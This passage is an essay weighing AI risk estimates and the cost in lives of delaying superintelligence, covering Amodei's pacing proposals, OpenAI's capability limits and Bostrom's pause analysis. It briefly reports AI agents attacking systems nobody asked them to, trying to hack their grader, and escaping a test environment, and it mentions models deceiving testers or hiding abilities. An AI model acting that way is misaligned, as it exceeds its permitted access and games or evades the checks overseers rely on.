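A company can underestimate danger even if everyone there is honest and unbiased. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, but researchers can't know this, and half estimate 10 percent and half estimate 30. If only people whose estimate is below 15 percent are willing to help build superintelligence, everyone at the company will think the risk is 10 percent. They will also become more confident in that estimate because all their colleagues agree with it.

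The same thing can happen between companies. If four developers are each as likely to underestimate the risk as to overestimate it, and their errors are independent, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one underestimates it. A company that does so is the most likely to launch first. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

Selection doesn't always favour optimists, because some worried researchers take these jobs to make the technology safer. The survey evidence is mixed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. But Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the 3 percent who worried most about extinction were about as common in industry as in universities. Karanam sorted most of those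 answers by hand. "Industry" also includes many companies that aren't trying to build superintelligence, so the result may not hold for those that are.

Once people have joined a project, commitment can replace selection as the cause of low risk estimates. A researcher who has spent ten years on the project, turned down other careers and defended it to her family would find it painful to conclude that it is too dangerous to finish. Money adds to this pressure, because a long pause could wipe out much of the value of an employee's shares. Shareholders would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, so they have a strong reason to want an accurate estimate of the risk. But an ordinary employee's opinion hardly affects when the company launches, so she loses almost nothing by being wrongly reassured, whereas deciding that the work is indefensible could mean giving up her job.

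A chief executive has different incentives, because a wrong estimate could lead directly to a disastrous launch. But he also spends much of his time persuading investors, recruits and politicians, and people who keep making a case often come to believe it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a related idea from the sociology of technology, that "distance lends enchantment". The people who work most closely with a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. If that is true of AI, an executive may be more confident than his engineers.

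People who warn about AI face similar pressures. An author whose book predicts extinction, or a charity that raises money to prevent it, would lose a great deal by announcing that the danger was small. Worried people also seek each other out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power was between 40 and 60 percent, about ten times the median of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The questions differed slightly, and AI had improved a lot between the surveys, but much of the gap is probably because people already worried about AI were more likely to attend.

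People who run surveys have their own leanings too. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that the organisation behind the 2023 survey focuses on existential risk. They think public debate pays too much attention to that risk, and they chose a question that makes it look like a minor concern. Field ran his survey while on an AI safety fellowship and found most of his safety researchers there. There were only about ten of them, so their very strong disagreement with the idea that people can always turn AI off (an average of 1.3 out of 5) may not be typical of safety researchers.

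The companies have much more money at stake than their critics, but nobody has measured whose estimates are more distorted. Averaging the two sides' estimates would give the right answer only if their biases were equally large.

### How to tell bias from disagreement

The most direct test would be to give experts a reason for hope that has no bearing on the danger. Researchers could ask half of them to read about how superintelligence might cure Alzheimer's and the other half to read something neutral, then ask everyone for the probability of catastrophe. If the first group gave lower probabilities, hope would be distorting their judgement. If both groups gave the same probabilities but the first was willing to accept a higher risk, the first group would only be valuing the benefit more. Field's survey used a similar design. He randomly gave each expert one of four texts, but three were warnings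 about technology and the fourth was a news article about preventing misuse, so none offered much hope.

Researchers could also ask people to estimate the risk before they apply to AI companies, a year after they join, and again after they leave. If the estimates were already low before people applied, selection would be the main cause. If they fell after people received shares and rose after they sold them, money would be the more likely cause. New employees also learn things that outsiders don't know, so it would help to compare them with people who had the same access but no shares, such as outside testers.

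Developers could also record forecasts in advance of whether a new model will fail in specific ways, such as deceiving its testers or breaking out of its test environment. Unlike an estimate of the chance of human extinction, these forecasts can be checked afterwards. Suppose a company gave each of ten such failures a 5 percent chance, and three of them happened. If the failures were independent and the company's estimates were right, the chance of three or more would be only about 1 percent, so the estimates were almost certainly too low. A critic who predicted seven failures should also have to explain why only three happened.

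Outside experts have already made some checkable forecasts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if developers and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. Checking these forecasts will be a weak test of them, because if each chance was exactly 10 percent and the risks were independent, there would still be a 15 percent chance that none of the 18 catastrophes happened.

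People with no stake in the answer can still forecast badly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records on other subjects put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while AI specialists put it at 3 percent. The same forecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasters had less reason to be biased than the specialists, but they knew less about AI, and their Olympiad forecast was less accurate.

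Developers and critics could also say in advance what would change their minds. A developer might write down that it will double its estimate of the risk if a model hides its abilities in more than one test in a hundred. If that happens and the developer leaves its estimate unchanged, it will have to give a reason, and outsiders can judge whether the reason is good.

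## What a slowdown would cost in lives

However carefully people estimate the risk, someone still has to decide when to launch superintelligence, and anyone who chooses to wait has to answer for the patients who die in the meantime. In his manifesto, Marc Andreessen called such deaths "a form of murder". In the same passage, which TechRadar quoted, he wrote that AI could fix scores of common causes of death, including car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire.

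### Whether delay is a kind of killing

Andreessen is right that a government that forbids a company to finish a cure would bear some responsibility for the deaths the cure would have prevented. People who favour a slowdown might reply that they would only be failing to save people, not killing them. But the government in this case is more like a man who holds back a lifeguard than a passer-by who doesn't jump in after a drowning swimmer, and holding back the lifeguard is much worse.

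"Murder" still seems the wrong word. Holding back the lifeguard is terrible because the rescue would probably work and would endanger nobody else. But suppose his only boat is full of passengers and might sink on the way. Someone who made him check the hull first wouldn't be a murderer, even if the swimmer drowned. A developer that delays its own model is more like a lifeguard who decides to check the hull himself.

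Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and Andreessen's standard applies to those deaths too. If a legislator who blocks a cure is responsible for deaths he never wanted, then a developer whose AI unintentionally kills people is responsible for their deaths, and would have caused them more directly.

Andreessen also writes as if the cures were certain. When a trial has shown that a drug saves one patient in ten, a regulator can estimate how many people will die if she approves it a month late. There has been no such trial of superintelligence, so the deaths from delaying it are harder to estimate. They still count, since a 10 percent chance of saving a million people is worth about as much as saving 100,000 for certain. But the catastrophe is speculative too, so a critic who dismisses the cures as guesswork can't treat extinction as a fact. The calculation should include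 both, weighted by how likely they are.

His examples don't clearly support building superintelligence. Self-driving cars can prevent crashes even if all they can do is drive, and a government could slow work on the most powerful general models without restricting those cars.

### Counting the deaths

At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-week delay comes to about 7.1 million deaths. That figure is right only if every cure arrives exactly six weeks later than it would have and the cures would have prevented every one of those deaths. Bostrom himself expects that about 16,000 people a day would still die after a successful launch, which brings the total down to about 6.5 million.

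The first assumption is harder to judge. The number of lives lost falls only if something other than AI is holding up the cures. Slow trials and a slow rollout don't reduce it by themselves, because if they start six weeks late, they also finish six weeks late. But suppose an AI designs a drug in January instead of November, and the hospital that will test it has no room until March. The trial starts in March either way, so the delay harms nobody. Where drugs have to wait for trials, much of a short delay could have no effect.

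Medical research also continues during a delay in training. In November 2026 Anthropic put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that this didn't affect the models people already use, so a biologist using Claude could carry on as before. The blog Continuations argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can do. If that is also true of drug companies and hospitals, they couldn't have made full use of a better model right away.

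Finally, delaying training by six weeks can delay AI capabilities by much less. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

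Lifland expects a longer delay from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones. These delays add up because each generation of AI helps build the next, but the waiting periods would have to apply to every new model from now on. The table converts the estimates into deaths at 170,000 a day, on the generous assumption that cures would be delayed as long as the milestone and would prevent every death.

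| Measure | Milestone | Median delay | Most deaths it could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 340,000 to 510,000 |
| 14-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 4.8 million |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 18 to 26 million |

The 7.1 million deaths during a six-week delay are less than a tenth of 1 percent of the roughly 8.2 billion that a catastrophe would cause. If every death counts equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.09 percentage points, or one chance in 1,150. If superintelligence arrives only two or three days later, a reduction of one chance in about 19,000 is enough.

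But a delay that hardly slows AI may not make it much safer either. Two extra days are unlikely to solve anything by themselves, so the benefit of Anthropic's delay has to come mainly from what its staff do with the time. Rojas reported that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects that included alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend.

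### How Amodei came to argue for pacing

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, even though losing his father a few years before a cure arrived might have inclined him towards Andreessen's argument. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

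When campaigners first proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because he couldn't see what researchers would do with the time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or launch cyberattacks, and he compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, so he now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

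By the same count, a one-year delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths and a two-year delay to at most 124 million. These delays would be worth it if they lowered the probability of catastrophe by at least about 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points respectively. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says that Amodei has repeatedly put the risk at 15 to 25 percent. If the risk is that high, a two-year delay would be justified even if it removed only a tenth of the risk, and he expects it to remove much more. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent couldn't justify a two-year delay on this count, even if it removed the risk entirely.

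His September plan had three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on limits to the pace of AI, and those countries would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In November Amodei added proposals for legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei also announced a six-week delay in pretraining to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called its length "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

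He still rejects a pause, partly because of the benefits and his fear of authoritarian rivals. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The same commenter gives another argument against Anthropic stopping alone. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds superintelligence first and a 60 percent chance when a rival does, Anthropic would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. The arithmetic is right, but every company can make the same argument about itself. If all four leading developers think they are the most careful, all four will keep racing, and at least three of them will be wrong. An agreement that binds everyone would avoid this problem, which is presumably why Amodei wants one.

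### OpenAI's limits on capability

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and Brockman published a different plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", partly because AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases, but propose limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

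They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next word about as well as someone choosing at random among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it measures danger only indirectly. Extra training could make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

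A limit on AI capability leads to more deaths only if it rules out AI that medicine needs. If AI below the first limit could already do most of a brilliant biologist's work, few patients would lose anything. If reversing ageing needs far more capable AI, patients would have to wait until a company could prove that its safeguards worked, which might take one year or thirty.

Nobody can estimate that wait yet, because OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. A limit that loosens only after proof of safety could hold a company back for years, if someone other than the company judged the proof. So Downes (2026), a Canadian education researcher, was a little unfair to call the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

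OpenAI has at least shown that it will sometimes pause its work. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from its test environment, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### Too weak or too costly

Lifland supports most of what Amodei proposes but thinks it falls far short. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and expects that making the risk very low will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement will probably also be needed. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an agreement. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing.

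The number of deaths is a much stronger argument against this plan than against Anthropic's six weeks. A ten-year delay could cause up to 620 million deaths, so it would have to lower the risk by about 7.6 percentage points to be justified. Lifland would no doubt say that it would lower the risk by that much.

Amodei believes that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by adopting good safety practices that its rivals then copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic still has to race towards superintelligence to stay in the lead, which encourages others to race too, and that even its best practices are "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can make the risks very small. These objections matter for the count of lives because a year's delay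 justifies the deaths it causes only if the work done in that year succeeds.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. He doubts that outside evaluators would stay independent if they worked in Anthropic's offices and could earn several times as much by joining its staff. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He wants governments to handle enforcement. Amodei now also asks for laws on evaluators, so the two mostly disagree about whether companies should help write those laws.

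Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) in early September that the companies' initial slowdowns were a good first step, but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than decisions each company made for itself.

The chief executive of Nvidia argued against a slowdown at the conference where Amodei repeated his call for one, saying "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so it would lose money in a slowdown, though that doesn't make him wrong. The investor David Sacks complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Medicine is one of them, although its regulation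 can be slow.

### How a pause could go wrong

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause may do more harm by backfiring than through the deaths that occur while it lasts.

A pause might come too early, so that people decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Campaigners could also fail to get a pause and then lose credibility when no catastrophe follows. Amodei answers the first worry by saying that models are finally worth studying. The second is harder to answer, because if nothing happens, many people will mistakenly think that someone who warned of a 20 percent risk was wrong.

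Regulation might add paperwork without improving safety. Bostrom thinks a rule that lets companies proceed once they meet safety standards, which is roughly what OpenAI wants, could in theory be better than a ban, but that the standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

Development might also continue in secret, in less careful countries, or in the military if a pause exempted national security. Some of these dangers exist without a pause, since armies already want AI, so they count against a pause only to the extent that it would make them worse. Bostrom suggests that America and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. This seems more realistic than a permanent worldwide ban, because large data centres are hard to hide.

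Even a pause that everyone obeyed could end badly. If chips and algorithms kept improving while companies trained no new models, AI might leap forward when the pause ended, giving people no chance to get used to the systems in between. Limits on research as well as training would reduce the leap, and Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. But governments would need more intrusive powers to enforce such a cap, and Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could make the world more totalitarian.

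A pause would lead to the most deaths if it was meant to be short but never ended. If superintelligence would save everyone, a ban that lasted for the lifetime of people now alive would lead to 8.2 billion preventable deaths. A 1 percent chance of such a ban therefore amounts to 82 million expected deaths, about as many as a 16-month delay would cause. Someone who counts the deaths during a three-month pause but ignores this chance may be leaving out most of the expected deaths.

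That chance depends on who pauses. Bostrom worries least about a leading company using up some of its own lead, because the delay ends once a rival catches up. Anthropic's six weeks are close to this, and have almost no chance of becoming permanent. A government ban could last longer, and a worldwide ban longer still, because development could not continue elsewhere. A treaty could lower the chance by setting an end date that governments would have to vote to extend, though that date might arrive before the AI was safe.
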